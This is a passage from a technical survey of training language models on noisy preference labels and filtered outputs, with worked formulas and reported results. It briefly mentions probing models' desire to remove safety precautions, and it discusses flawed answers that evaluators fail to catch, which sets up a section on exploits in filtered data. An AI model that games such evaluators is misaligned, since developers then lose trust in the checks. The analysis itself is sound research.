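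Lambert recommends that most developers start with DPO on pairs judged by a model, because it is cheap and makes different datasets easy to test. But he expects the gap to persist as companies that already use reinforcement learning to train reasoning extend it to preferences.

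## Wrong labels in preference data and how they are corrected

DPO treats every label as correct. If an annotator picked the worse answer, training makes that answer more probable and the better one less so. Training a reward model on the same label raises the worse answer's score and lowers the better one's. Such labels may be common, since estimates of their share in HH-RLHF range from about 25% to 39%. Developers can change the loss so that wrong labels do less harm, or correct the labels before training.

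### How hard a reversed label pulls

In both methods, a label affects training more strongly the more the model's scores contradict it, so a reversed label has the strongest effect where the model correctly scores the better answer far above the worse one. The table shows the labels' average effect at different margins (the better answer's score minus the worse answer's) when a random 20% of labels are wrong.

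| Margin | Pull from correct labels | Pull from reversed labels | Reversed labels' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 36% |
| 1.39 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 83% |

If $e$ is the share of wrong labels, the opposing effects of correct and wrong labels balance when the better answer scores $\log\frac{1-e}{e}$ higher than the worse one. This margin is 1.39 when 20% of labels are wrong and 0.41 when 40% are, which is smaller than it should be in both cases.

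This balance depends on wrong labels on some pairs being offset by correct labels on similar ones. Most pairs have only one label, though, and a large model can memorise it. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *PORT*, point out that once the model separates most of the correctly labelled pairs, the reversed labels increasingly dominate the DPO updates and the model tends to memorise them.

### Which pairs have the wrong labels

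*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) describes two kinds of labeling error. In the first, every label has the same chance of being reversed. In the second, errors are more likely when the two answers have similar rewards. The label is correct with probability $\sigma(g/\omega)$, where $g$ is the true gap in reward and $\omega$ sets the amount of noise. When $\omega$ is 2, about 44% of labels are wrong at a gap of 0.5 and 18% at a gap of 3. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly would halve every gap but still rank the answers correctly.

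Labelling errors that correlate with a feature of the answer, such as its length, are more dangerous than random ones. Suppose the better answer is the longer one in half of all pairs. Annotators pick the better answer 90% of the time when it is longer but only 50% of the time when it is shorter, so the overall error rate is 30%. If those errors were random, the longer answer would win half the comparisons. Here it wins 70%, so the model learns to favour longer answers. More data of the same kind would only reinforce this bias.

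### Injecting errors on purpose

Researchers usually measure the damage from wrong labels by flipping some labels themselves. In *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025) used DPO to train Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, on UltraFeedback prompts with preferences from a reward model. When no preferences were flipped, a model judge preferred the trained model's answers to the dataset's chosen answers 43.8% of the time. This fell to 36.2% with 30% of preferences flipped and 27.0% with 60% flipped.

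Zhu and colleagues trained policies on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF. When they randomly flipped 20%, 30% and 40% of the labels, a safety model judged 45%, 42% and 38% of the DPO policy's answers safe. When they instead concentrated the errors on close pairs, at the 40% noise level, DPO did about as badly, but the corrections they tested recovered less of the loss. None of these experiments injected errors tied to a feature such as length, which are the most dangerous kind.

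### When learning survives the noise

Im and Li prove that a model can learn almost perfectly from very noisy labels if the data has the right shape. They represent each prompt by the language model's last internal representation of it, a point on a sphere in $d$ dimensions. Prompts for which one answer is right cluster around one direction, and prompts for which the opposite answer is right cluster around another. The number $\gamma$ measures how concentrated each cluster is. If the two directions are far enough apart, then with high probability the model ranks new pairs wrongly at a rate of at most

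$$c\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{d\,\gamma^2}{5(2+\gamma)}\right)$$

where $c$ is a constant, provided that the share of flipped labels $\epsilon$ satisfies

$$\epsilon \le \frac12 - O\!\left(\frac{2+\gamma}{\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{\log N}{N}}\right)$$

for a dataset of $N$ pairs. With enough pairs, the tolerable noise rate approaches 50%.

The guarantee depends heavily on its conditions. With 512 dimensions and $\gamma$ at 1, the exponential is about $10^{-15}$, but with $\gamma$ at 1/8 it is 0.47, which guarantees almost nothing. When the clusters are loose, the number of pairs needed grows at least as fast as $1/\big(\gamma^2(1-2\epsilon)^2\big)$, ignoring logarithms. Going from 10% to 40% flipped labels then requires about 16 times as much data, and halving $\gamma$ requires four times as much. Near 50% noise, the error rate rises roughly linearly towards chance.

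Im and Li tested whether wider gaps between clusters make training more tolerant of label noise by training Llama models on statements about two attitudes. The clusters were further apart for willingness to make acausal trades than for desire to remove safety precautions, and accuracy held up to a higher noise rate on the acausal trade statements. The gaps also varied by model, and an instruction-tuned Llama had the widest gaps and was least affected by noise. Developers can therefore measure the gap between clusters before training to judge how much label noise is tolerable.

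The theorem covers simple choices between two fixed responses and assumes that training stops early, before the model memorises labels. It concerns how accurately the model ranks pairs, not the quality of the answers it writes. Im and Li expect it to hold when flip rates vary between pairs, with the average rate in place of $\epsilon$. That seems plausible only if the rates are unrelated to the content of the pairs. In the length example, the average rate is 30%, but the model still learns the wrong preference.

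### Five corrections compared

Two studies flipped 30% of the preference labels and compared methods of correcting for the errors. The table's first column of results comes from Zhu and colleagues, who trained Llama-2-7B on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, and had a GPT model judge the answers. The other two columns come from *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization Under Noisy Preference Labels* (Qu, Li and Yuan, 2026), which compared each method with plain DPO on summaries and on dialogues from HH-RLHF. The score in these columns is 1 plus the share of wins minus the share of losses, so 1 means the method tied with plain DPO.

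| Method | What it changes | Instructions | Summaries | Dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | nothing | 56.8% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Label smoothing | softens every label | 60.5% | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Debiased loss | subtracts the expected effect of flips | 62.1% | 1.41 | 1.33 |
| Dr. DPO | one weight per pair | 61.6% | 1.52 | 1.44 |
| Learned weights | one weight per pair, set by a network | – | 1.53 | 1.61 |
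| PORT | one weight per token position | 67.6% | – | – |

**Label smoothing** replaces the loss $\ell$ with $(1-s)\,\ell + s\,\ell_{\mathrm{rev}}$, where $\ell_{\mathrm{rev}}$ is the loss for the same pair with its label reversed. Developers need only a rough estimate of the noise rate to choose $s$. Smoothing discourages memorisation because the model can no longer lower its loss by growing ever more confident. But wrong labels already reduce the margin the model learns, and smoothing reduces it further. If 20% of labels are wrong, setting $s$ to 0.2 lowers the margin that minimises the average loss from 1.39 to 0.75.

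That may explain why the two studies disagree about smoothing. Qu and colleagues trained a small set of added parameters for a single pass through the data. This gives a model little chance to memorise the data, so smoothing may have mostly weakened the training signal. The studies also used different data, starting models and judges.

### A loss that is right on average

The debiased loss subtracts part of the reversed loss instead of adding it:

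$$\hat\ell = \frac{(1-e)\,\ell - e\,\ell_{\mathrm{rev}}}{1-2e}$$

Let $\ell_t$ be the loss under the true label and $\ell_f$ the loss under the false one. The label is true with probability $1-e$ and false with probability $e$, so the average of $\hat\ell$ is

$$\frac{(1-e)\big[(1-e)\ell_t - e\,\ell_f\big] + e\big[(1-e)\ell_f - e\,\ell_t\big]}{1-2e} = \frac{\big[(1-e)^2 - e^2\big]\ell_t}{1-2e} = \ell_t$$

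The terms in $\ell_f$ cancel, and $(1-e)^2 - e^2$ equals $1-2e$. The average loss is therefore what it would be with clean labels. (The rescaled pass-or-fail rewards work by the same algebra.)

With $e = 0.2$ and a model that gives the better answer a lead of 0.8, the ordinary loss is 0.371 under the true label and 1.171 under the false one. The debiased loss is 0.104 for a correctly labelled pair and 1.438 for a reversed one. When 80% of pairs are labelled correctly, the debiased loss averages 0.371, which matches the ordinary loss under the true label. The ordinary loss would average 0.531.

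The correction makes training noisier. The gap between a pair's losses under its two possible labels grows by a factor of $1/(1-2e)$, which is 1.67 when 20% of labels are wrong and 5 when 40% are. The debiased loss also has no lower limit. At a margin of 5, a pair with $e = 0.2$ has a loss of −1.66, and a wider margin lowers it further. With one label per pair, a model that trains for too long can keep reducing the loss by memorising labels, including wrong ones.

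Developers must also know the error rate $e$. If they assume 20% when the true rate is 10%, the average loss becomes 1.17 times the loss on the correct label minus 0.17 times the loss on the incorrect one, which rewards overconfidence. In experiments, researchers know how many labels they flipped, but the total error rate can differ because some labels may already have been wrong. If 25% of HH-RLHF's labels were already wrong, flipping a random 40% would leave 45% wrong.

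The correction fails when errors depend on a feature of the answers, even if the error rate is exact. In the length example, $e$ is 0.3. Where the better answer is shorter, labels split evenly, and the corrected loss still favours neither answer. Where the better answer is longer, the corrected loss pushes the margin up without limit, which strengthens the bias towards length.

### Giving doubtful labels less weight

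Weighting can in principle correct errors that vary between pairs. Suppose 90% of reliable verdicts would favour the first of two answers, but 20% of labels flip. Only 74% of labels then favour it, and the margin that DPO learns falls from 2.20 to 1.05. Qu and colleagues prove that the right weights restore the original margin. Here, labels for the first answer would need about 3.2 times the weight of labels for the second. But calculating that ratio requires knowing what share of reliable verdicts would favour each answer, and developers don't have that information.

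Qu and colleagues therefore train a small network to set the weights from the policy's implicit rewards. Instead of using clean labels, they translate prompts into Chinese and back, and adjust the network so that the policy's preferences stay the same. On summaries with 20% of labels flipped, unflipped pairs had an average weight of 0.72 and flipped pairs 0.33. On dialogues with 40% flipped, the averages were 0.52 and 0.50, so the network barely distinguished them. A policy that consistently prefers long answers would also keep the same preferences after translation.

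PORT weights each token position within a pair separately, because a rejected answer can contain sound passages. At each position, it compares the probabilities the policy assigns to the chosen and rejected tokens, relative to other tokens in the batch, and gives less weight where the rejected token ranks much higher. It doesn't need to know the noise rate or use a second model. Zhu and colleagues show that when labels are flipped at random, their guarantee of improvement fails near the start of training, because lowering a pair's weight then removes more good signal than noise. The method also compares tokens by position, though the tenth token of one answer may have nothing to do with the tenth token of the other.

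Kim and colleagues' method, DPO-PRO, uses soft labels, such as the share of a judge's repeated votes that favor one response. It moves each label a limited distance away from the model's current preference, and moves it furthest when the votes are divided. At one setting, a 75% preference that agrees with the model's becomes 61%, while a 99% preference becomes 96%. Single yes-or-no labels don't change, so with them the method is identical to DPO.

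Plain DPO can outperform Dr. DPO and DPO-PRO when the labels are good. Kim and colleagues trained Llama 3 to write rules for allocating health workers' calls to mothers in an Indian health programme. With no added noise, DPO won 55.0% of comparisons with the rules in the training data, Dr. DPO 40.0% and DPO-PRO 35.3%. With 30% of preferences flipped, DPO won 45.0%, Dr. DPO 54.8% and DPO-PRO 63.9%. DPO-PRO's win rate nearly doubled with worse labels, which is odd and suggests that these results vary a lot between runs. On UltraFeedback, the model judge favoured DPO over DPO-PRO by small margins both without noise and at 30% noise, and favoured DPO-PRO only at 60%.

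### Dropping or reversing suspect pairs

Developers can also remove the pairs they distrust. Suppose 20 of 100 labels are wrong, and a detector flags 14 of them along with 16 correct ones. Dropping all 30 leaves 6 wrong labels among 70, or 9%. Reversing all 30 would fix 14 labels but make 16 correct ones wrong, leaving 22 wrong among 100. Reversing lowers the error rate only when more than half of the flagged labels are wrong, while dropping lowers it whenever flagged labels are wrong more often than labels overall. However, the correct pairs lost by dropping are often the hard ones.

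ROPO combines repeated filtering with a loss that tolerates noise. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, compared it with DPO trained on the same data and found that ROPO did worse when the labels were fairly clean and better when they were noisy. It won 25.9% of comparisons on Nectar, a fairly clean dataset, and 69.3% after they flipped 30% of the labels.

The study's own method, PLC-DPO, estimates during training whether each pair is correct, flipped or tied. It takes the policy's current margin in favour of the chosen answer and standardises it against recent pairs to get $z$. The score for correct rises with $z$, the score for flipped falls with $z$, and the score for tied falls as $z$ moves away from zero. A softmax turns these scores into shares. If the options start out equal, a pair whose margin is one standard deviation below average counts as 91% flipped, 6% tied and 2% correct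 under the study's main settings. The loss uses these shares to weight ordinary DPO (correct), DPO with the label reversed (flipped) and a term that shrinks the margin (tied). The method uses plain DPO for the first 7% of training and whenever no option stands out.

PLC-DPO doesn't need to be given a noise rate or clean labels. On Nectar, its win rate against DPO was 50.0% with the original labels and 72.3% with 30% of them flipped. Its win rate averaged 60.5% across 57 combinations of dataset, model and test. On one model, removing the flipped option lowered the average from 59.0% to 51.6%, while removing the tied option lowered it by only 1.4 points. Without the initial DPO phase and the fallback, PLC-DPO did slightly worse than DPO.

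The method depends on the policy already being able to distinguish better answers from worse ones. With 20% of labels flipped, a flipped pair got a higher "flipped" share than an unflipped one 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When Cho and colleagues flipped only hard pairs, that figure was 29% with 5% of labels flipped and 59% with 30% flipped. With 5% flipped, the method also classed 26% of all pairs as mainly flipped. Some of those labels were probably wrong to begin with, but because $z$ is relative to other pairs, some pairs will look suspicious even if every label is correct.

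### Repairing the labels

Better loss functions cannot add information that the labels lack, so some developers collect new verdicts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, collected 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million after curation. People and models first worked together on about a million pairs over eight rounds. In each round, the researchers trained a reward model, found the human-verified pairs it got wrong, and retrieved similar unverified pairs. A group of language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, with comparable human-labelled examples in the prompt. For the remaining millions, reward models checked the labels and the language models settled disagreements.

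In tests on the first round, relabelling by models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could be chance. Human curation raised it by 2.3 points. Giving the models similar human-labelled examples added 0.9 points over model labelling without them.

Human annotators also needed help. In a separate test, those who saw only the conversation and the two answers achieved a gain of 0.4 points from a starting score of 71.0. Notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain increased the gain to 1.1 points. The full procedure, which required a web search for factual claims and running the code for programming questions, increased it to 3.2 points. Annotators could consult language models but had to make the final decision themselves.

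Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve on the initial model, while adding curated pairs kept raising the score. Adding discarded pairs back with their labels reversed raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. This suggests that many of the discarded labels were probably backwards.

An audit takes less work if it rescores the pairs with an existing reward model, as Djuhera and colleagues did before building their mixture. Compared with the best public dataset, their first version, filtered only by score and prompt quality, barely raised Llama's overall average, from 53.96 to 54.16, and made the model worse at following instructions, programming and competition mathematics. The filter had removed many information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding back 20,000 pairs chosen by task raised the average to 56.04.

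### When one evaluator cleans another's labels

An audit of this kind finds only the errors that the auditor doesn't share. Suppose 15 of 100 labels are wrong, 10 through random slips and 5 because the annotators preferred longer answers. A reward model with the same preference for length might catch 9 of the slips and none of the length errors. Correcting those 9 leaves 6 wrong labels, but the share caused by length rises from a third to five sixths. Djuhera and colleagues got similar results from a second reward model, which makes it less likely that a quirk of the first explains them but does not rule out a bias common to both.

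Human verification in Skywork-Reward-V2 partly addresses the problem of wrong labels, especially where a search or a test run showed which response was better. But most of the 26 million pairs were never checked by a person, and the pipeline kept many of them because a reward model agreed with the existing label.

The same problem can affect the evaluation. Cho and colleagues checked PLC-DPO's decisions against an independent reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, whose preferences differed from 22.9% of the labels in a sample of UltraFeedback. The method's "flipped" shares predicted those differences fairly well. But Skywork-Reward-V2 also judged most of the study's comparisons, so any bias it shared with the policy would have improved both results. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the 7-billion-parameter policy instead, PLC-DPO still beat DPO, but its win rate on one set of 80 prompts fell from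 76.9% to 61.3%.

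## Filtering: training only on outputs that pass

Rejection-sampling fine-tuning drops the outputs that fail the evaluator's check and trains on the rest, whereas dropping suspect preference pairs is an optional repair for DPO. The remaining data doesn't mark any answer as bad, so the result depends entirely on which answers pass the check.

### The algorithm

One round has five steps:

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the model.
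2. Have the evaluator judge every answer.
3. Keep the answers that pass, or those with the highest scores.
4. Remove duplicates.
5. Fine-tune the model to imitate the remaining answers.

Developers can then repeat the round with the new model. Lambert says they typically sample 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt, at a temperature (a setting for randomness) of 0.7 to 1.0, because a lower temperature would make the answers too similar.

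The term "rejection sampling" comes from statistics, where it means accepting each draw with a calculated probability so that the accepted draws follow a chosen distribution. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that many papers on language models instead use the term for picking the best of $n$ answers.

Filtering methods differ mainly in which model they sample from and which they train. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) contrasts two of them. STaR (2022) samples one answer per problem, shows the model the correct answer when a problem is difficult, and retrains the original model in every round. RAFT (2023) samples several answers from the current model and continues training that model.

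### The link to policy gradients

Suppose the policy has just sampled $M$ answers to a prompt, and each gets a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. The policy-gradient step without a baseline is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} r_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) \;=\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i:\,r_i=1} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

The right-hand side is an imitation step on the passing answers. *RL's Razor* (2025) extends this to a whole training run by proving that policy-gradient training with such rewards amounts to alternating between filtering the policy's samples and moving the policy towards the ones that passed.

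On fresh samples, leaving out the failing answers does less harm than it seems to, because subtracting a baseline, which would give those answers negative weight, would not change the average update. Leaving them out mostly makes the updates noisier. For example, if the policy always answers a prompt correctly, the filter keeps every answer and training favours whichever wordings happened to be sampled. These random pushes can add up until the policy uses only a few wordings, whereas GRPO gives such a group no weight. On a fixed dataset, leaving out the failing answers does more harm, because the model can develop new mistakes as it trains and no example marks them as mistakes.

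The way developers average the kept answers also matters. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that dividing by all $M$ samples, as above, maximises the average pass rate $p$. Dividing by the number of passing answers, so that every prompt with a pass counts equally, maximises something close to the average of $\log p$. GRPO's objective is close to $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$. The table shows how much each objective values a small rise in a prompt's pass rate, assuming large groups:

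| Current pass rate | Divide by all samples | Divide by passing samples | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 20 | 4.6 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 95% | 1 | 1.05 | 4.6 |

With only eight samples, the 20 falls to about 6.7, because two thirds of groups at that pass rate contain no passing answer and developers skip them. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these objectives to the plain pass rate. They add that no objective helps if the model never produces a correct answer.

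Many developers sample only once, from the starting model, and then train for several epochs. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025) shows that this moves the policy towards the starting model's distribution with the failing answers removed. In the pencil example, the four answers start at 25% each, and the target is 50% for A and 50% for B, even though B is unsound.

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same procedure as maximising a lower bound on the expected reward. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) proves this briefly from the inequality $u \ge 1 + \log u$, where $u$ is the ratio of an answer's current probability to its probability when it was sampled. The two sides are equal at $u = 1$, but at $u = 5$ the right-hand side is 2.6, so the bound loosens as the policy moves away from the model that generated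 the data. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by importance-weighting the kept answers, and report 66.7% on AIME 2024.

Leaving out old failures keeps filtered training stable, because raising the probability of good answers has a natural limit. Training on failures can lower the probability of bad answers indefinitely, which can ruin the model, according to *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025).

### How pure the kept data is

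Let $c$ be the share of sampled answers that are correct, $a$ the evaluator's false-positive rate and $b$ its false-negative rate. The purity of the kept data, meaning the share that is correct, is

$$\text{purity} = \frac{c\,(1-b)}{c\,(1-b) + (1-c)\,a}$$

Even if an evaluator's error rates are the same on every prompt, filtering is least trustworthy on hard prompts, where good training examples are most useful, because more of the samples are wrong. For example, an evaluator might accept 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 samples are correct, it keeps 180 correct answers and 80 wrong ones, so 69% of the kept answers are correct. If only 50 are correct, it keeps 45 correct answers and 95 wrong ones, and the share falls to 32%.

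Reducing false positives increases purity, the share of passing outputs that are correct, much more than reducing false negatives does. When 5% of samples are correct, eliminating false negatives would raise purity only from 32% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 49%. Reaching 90% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.5%.

Filtered data can improve a model even if some of it is wrong. A model that is right 5% of the time can improve by training on a dataset in which 32% of the outputs are correct. If the model learned to match the kept data exactly and the evaluator's errors remained random, 81% of the data kept in a second round would be correct, and 97% in a third.

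Systematic errors do not disappear this way. Suppose the evaluator passes 10% of wrong answers, and these all share a flaw it never detects. After one round, 68% of the kept answers have the flaw. Once the model is trained to imitate them, all its flawed answers pass again, and only 30% of the answers kept in the second round are correct.

### Better tests for programs

He and colleagues measured purity directly in HardTestGen, their system for generating program tests. They compared its tests with those of TACO, an existing set of programming problems, on programs by a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and by GPT-4o. The table shows the share of passing programs that were correct:

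| Difficulty | Qwen, TACO tests | Qwen, new tests | GPT-4o, TACO tests | GPT-4o, new tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 96.4% | 95.2% | 99.8% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 97.2% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 70.8% | 90.9% | 94.1% |
| 4 and above | 17.8% | 55.9% | 63.3% | 82.4% |

Purity falls with difficulty in every column, as the formula predicts, and the better tests help most on the harder problems. Purity also depends on the model that wrote the programs. On the hardest problems, the TACO tests gave a purity of 17.8% for the weaker model and 63.3% for the stronger one. Different error rates probably contribute to the gaps between models, because weaker programmers more often write programs that are correct but too slow, which small tests miss.

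To see how filtering affects training, He and colleagues sampled five solutions per problem from Qwen3-4B and selected 4,989 problems with at least one pass and one failure under the new tests. They then fine-tuned the same model on one solution per problem, chosen in three different ways, and tested it on 105 other problems:

| Solutions used for training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten |
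|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.5% | 56.2% |
| Failing | 34.0% | 54.9% |
| Random | 32.8% | 57.1% |
| Passing | 36.0% | 60.0% |

The model trained on passing solutions was the best of the three fine-tuned models, but even it did worse than the starting model on a single attempt. With only 105 problems, some of these differences may be chance. The experiment shows that it matters whether solutions pass the new tests, but not how much better the new tests are than the old ones as a filter. He and colleagues compared the two sets of tests only for reinforcement learning, where the model trained with the new tests solved 39.4% of problems in one attempt and 64.8% within ten, against 37.0% and 57.1% with TACO's tests.

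### Choosing a threshold

When the evaluator gives scores, developers set the minimum score an answer needs to stay in the data. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Threshold | Kept per 1,000, a fifth correct | Purity | Kept per 1,000, a twentieth correct | Purity |
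|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 295 | 57% | 193 | 22% |
| 1 | 118 | 85% | 47 | 54% |
| 2 | 33 | 97% | 9 | 86% |

A stricter threshold raises the share of kept answers that are correct but keeps fewer answers, and the loss is greatest on hard prompts. If about 85% of the kept answers must be correct, developers can keep 118 of every 1,000 answers on prompts where a fifth are correct, but only nine where a twentieth are. A single threshold for all prompts therefore either lets through many wrong answers on the hard ones or keeps very few answers to them.

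Filtering also reduces variety, because some prompts lose all their answers and the remaining answers tend to share the features the evaluator scores highest. Removing exact duplicates restores little variety, since two answers can make the same argument in different words. Raising the threshold also stops improving purity if the evaluator badly overrates a few answers. If it gives one wrong answer in a thousand an extremely high score, the overrated answers that pass a threshold of 4 outnumber the correct ones by about three to one, even when a fifth of the samples are correct.

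### Why easy problems fill the data

If developers keep every passing answer, each prompt contributes examples in proportion to its pass rate. With a perfect checker and 100 samples each, a prompt the model solves 80% of the time supplies 80 examples and one it solves 5% of the time supplies five. *DART-Math* (2024) found this imbalance in a public dataset made by rejection sampling from the training problems of MATH, a set of competition problems. The hardest of the five difficulty levels had the most problems originally, but more than half of them were missing from the filtered data, and the rest supplied only 10.5% of the answers. The problems were rarely impossible, since the models in the study found a correct final answer to more than 99% of a set of test problems when given enough attempts.

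Developers can cap how many answers each prompt contributes and sample more often where the model struggles. *DAST* (2025) multiplies the number of samples for prompts it rates as challenging. *Dual-Phase LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes successive rounds with, for example, 2, 10 and 100 attempts per problem, so that harder problems get the most attempts. At a pass rate of 5%, the chance of at least one correct answer is 10% with two attempts, 40% with ten and over 99% with 100.

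Wrong answers that the evaluator accepted make up a larger share of the data when it is balanced between easy and hard prompts. The evaluator described earlier accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it checks 100 answers to an easy prompt, 80 of them correct, and 100 answers to a hard prompt, 5 of them correct, it keeps 74 easy answers and 14 hard ones, and 87% of the combined data is correct. Capping the data at ten answers per prompt raises the hard prompt's share from 16% to half, but lowers the share of correct answers to 65%. Developers who want more hard examples therefore need a stricter check for those prompts.

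### A controlled comparison with GRPO

GRPO also filters, because it learns nothing from groups of outputs with identical rewards. Its advantage over simple filtering may therefore come from which prompts it learns from rather than how it learns. Chaudhry (2026) tested this in *Is It RL or Data?* by giving both methods the same prompts and verifier.

The task was to take a range of whole numbers, apply several filters and transformations, and compute a final result such as a count or a median. A program checked the answer exactly. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts: 100 easy problems, 100 of mixed difficulty, and a curated set of the 73 mixed problems that the starting model had solved one to seven times in eight attempts. Those 73 are the prompts most likely to give GRPO a signal.

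For filtering, Chaudhry sampled 192 answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones, removed exact duplicates and trained on the rest for several passes. This method got a search over learning rates and training lengths, with 27 runs in all. GRPO used a recipe from earlier work with no tuning, and sampled new answers from the current policy at each of 300 steps. The table gives average accuracy on 300 new problems over three runs:

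| Training prompts | Filtering | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 points |
| Mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 points |
| Curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 points |

The starting model scored 67.3%, so filtering barely changed accuracy. Chaudhry had predicted that curated prompts would let filtering recover most of GRPO's advantage, but they didn't help filtering at all. Most of the improvement from GRPO training on mixed and curated prompts came from the hardest third of the test problems. The starting model solved 29.0% of those, the filtered models 23.3% to 29.7%, and the GRPO models 58.0% with mixed prompts and 52.7% with curated prompts.

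These scores come from tests in which the model always chose its most probable token. When Chaudhry sampled answers at random instead, filtering did raise accuracy, from 42.5% to between 51.2% and 54.4%. But a GRPO run that rewarded the model only for stating a final answer clearly, whether or not it was right, reached 60.3%, so better formatting could explain the whole gain.

Chaudhry also repeated the filtering for three rounds on the curated prompts, sampling each time from the latest model. Accuracy rose from 66.9% to 70.1%, which recovers 3.2 points, or about 30%, of the 10.9-point gap. That share is uncertain because the repeated version also trained on more examples for more steps, and running the same model on another machine could change its score by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 70% combines the effects of several differences, including learning from failures, far more frequent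 resampling and a higher learning rate.

GRPO had 19,200 samples for the curated prompts and filtering had only 14,016, but GRPO's lead was similar on the other two sets, where both methods had the same number of samples. GRPO's answers were also longer and hit the length limit more often. Even if every cut-off answer from GRPO counted as wrong and every cut-off answer from filtering counted as right, GRPO would still lead by at least 6 points.

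The result covers one synthetic task and one model, and Chaudhry trained only a small set of parameters added to that model. The filter was also basic, with no cap on the number of answers kept per prompt. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 mixed prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 training answers. Since GRPO gained most on hard problems, a better-balanced dataset might have narrowed the gap.

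### Studies that found the methods close

Xiong and colleagues found a much smaller difference on mathematics. They drew prompts from a collection of about 860,000 problems and sampled four answers to each of 1,024 problems per round, always from the current policy. They tuned every method and averaged accuracy over three benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 23.6% | 13.1% |
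| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT++ also trains only on correct answers, but it corrects for changes in the policy since sampling and clips large updates. It learned faster than GRPO at first, but slowed after about 100 rounds as its answers became less varied, and GRPO overtook it. Raising the upper clipping limit kept the answers more varied and improved its later results. Xiong and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers helps mainly by keeping the policy exploring.

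Training on some failed outputs did harm. With rewards of +1 and −1 and no baseline, training on a prompt with only wrong answers lowers the probability of all of them without favouring anything better. Removing such prompts gave Llama the largest improvement of any change tested, while dividing rewards by their standard deviation added little. GRPO automatically excludes these prompts from its updates, which may account for much of its lead over simpler policy-gradient methods.

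*RL in Name Only?* (2025) also reports that repeated supervised fine-tuning achieved results comparable to GRPO's on school mathematics and a number puzzle. The method used both correct and incorrect samples, so this result is weaker evidence that training on correct samples alone is enough. Chaudhry cites a study by Xinyu Zhu and colleagues in which training only on correct samples raised accuracy on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within many attempts. In the same study, penalising only incorrect samples often matched GRPO.

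Fresh samples are the most plausible reason for the different results. RAFT evaluates new answers in every round and rarely reuses a problem, while Chaudhry's main filtering method trained repeatedly on one set of answers to at most 100 problems. But the model and task also differed, and Chaudhry's repeated version refreshed its samples only three times. A direct test would filter fresh samples at every step, which no run in that study did.

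### Filters in large training pipelines

Lambert calls rejection sampling one of the most widely used and least documented methods of its kind, with no standard implementation. It was part of the training of Llama 2 Chat, Anthropic's early assistant and WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions by browsing the web. These projects involved open-ended answers, which developers usually filter with a reward model. Developers can apply rejection sampling after instruction tuning, after reinforcement learning or, as with DeepSeek-R1, between two stages of reinforcement learning.

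*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), Tencent's account of a model for robots and other physical agents, describes a recent pipeline with the same order. Reinforcement learning first improves the model's reasoning. The improved model then writes four solutions to each of a large pool of questions, and three checks decide what to keep:

- The final answer must reach a minimum reward, with a separate threshold for each type of task. Many tasks, such as drawing a box around an object, give partial credit, so a pass mark has to be chosen.
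- A language model judges whether the reasoning is coherent, free of repetition and based on what the image shows.
- The selection favours questions on which the kept solutions agree.

The last two checks address lucky guesses. On a question with four options, at least one of four random guesses is right 68% of the time, and an answer check alone would keep the correct guess along with its made-up reasoning. But favouring agreement also favours easy questions, because a model's solutions agree more often on them.

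About a million solutions remained. Tencent used them, along with ordinary questions and direct answers, to train the checkpoint from before instruction tuning. It did not continue training the model that wrote them, whose range of outputs had narrowed during reinforcement learning. Tencent reported that one round was enough, and followed it with a second stage of reinforcement learning. Used this way, filtering transfers what one model learned from rewards to another model through text alone.

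## What outputs that pass the filter can still teach

Filtered solutions can transfer useful reasoning from one model to another. They can transfer unwanted habits too, because imitation copies more than the filter judges. Suppose an output consists of some reasoning $z$ followed by an answer $a$. Fine-tuning then maximises

$$\log \pi_\theta(z, a \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(z \mid x) + \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, z)$$

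An answer check judges only $a$, while $z$ usually contains most of the tokens and so supplies most of the training signal.

### A few exploits among thousands of good examples

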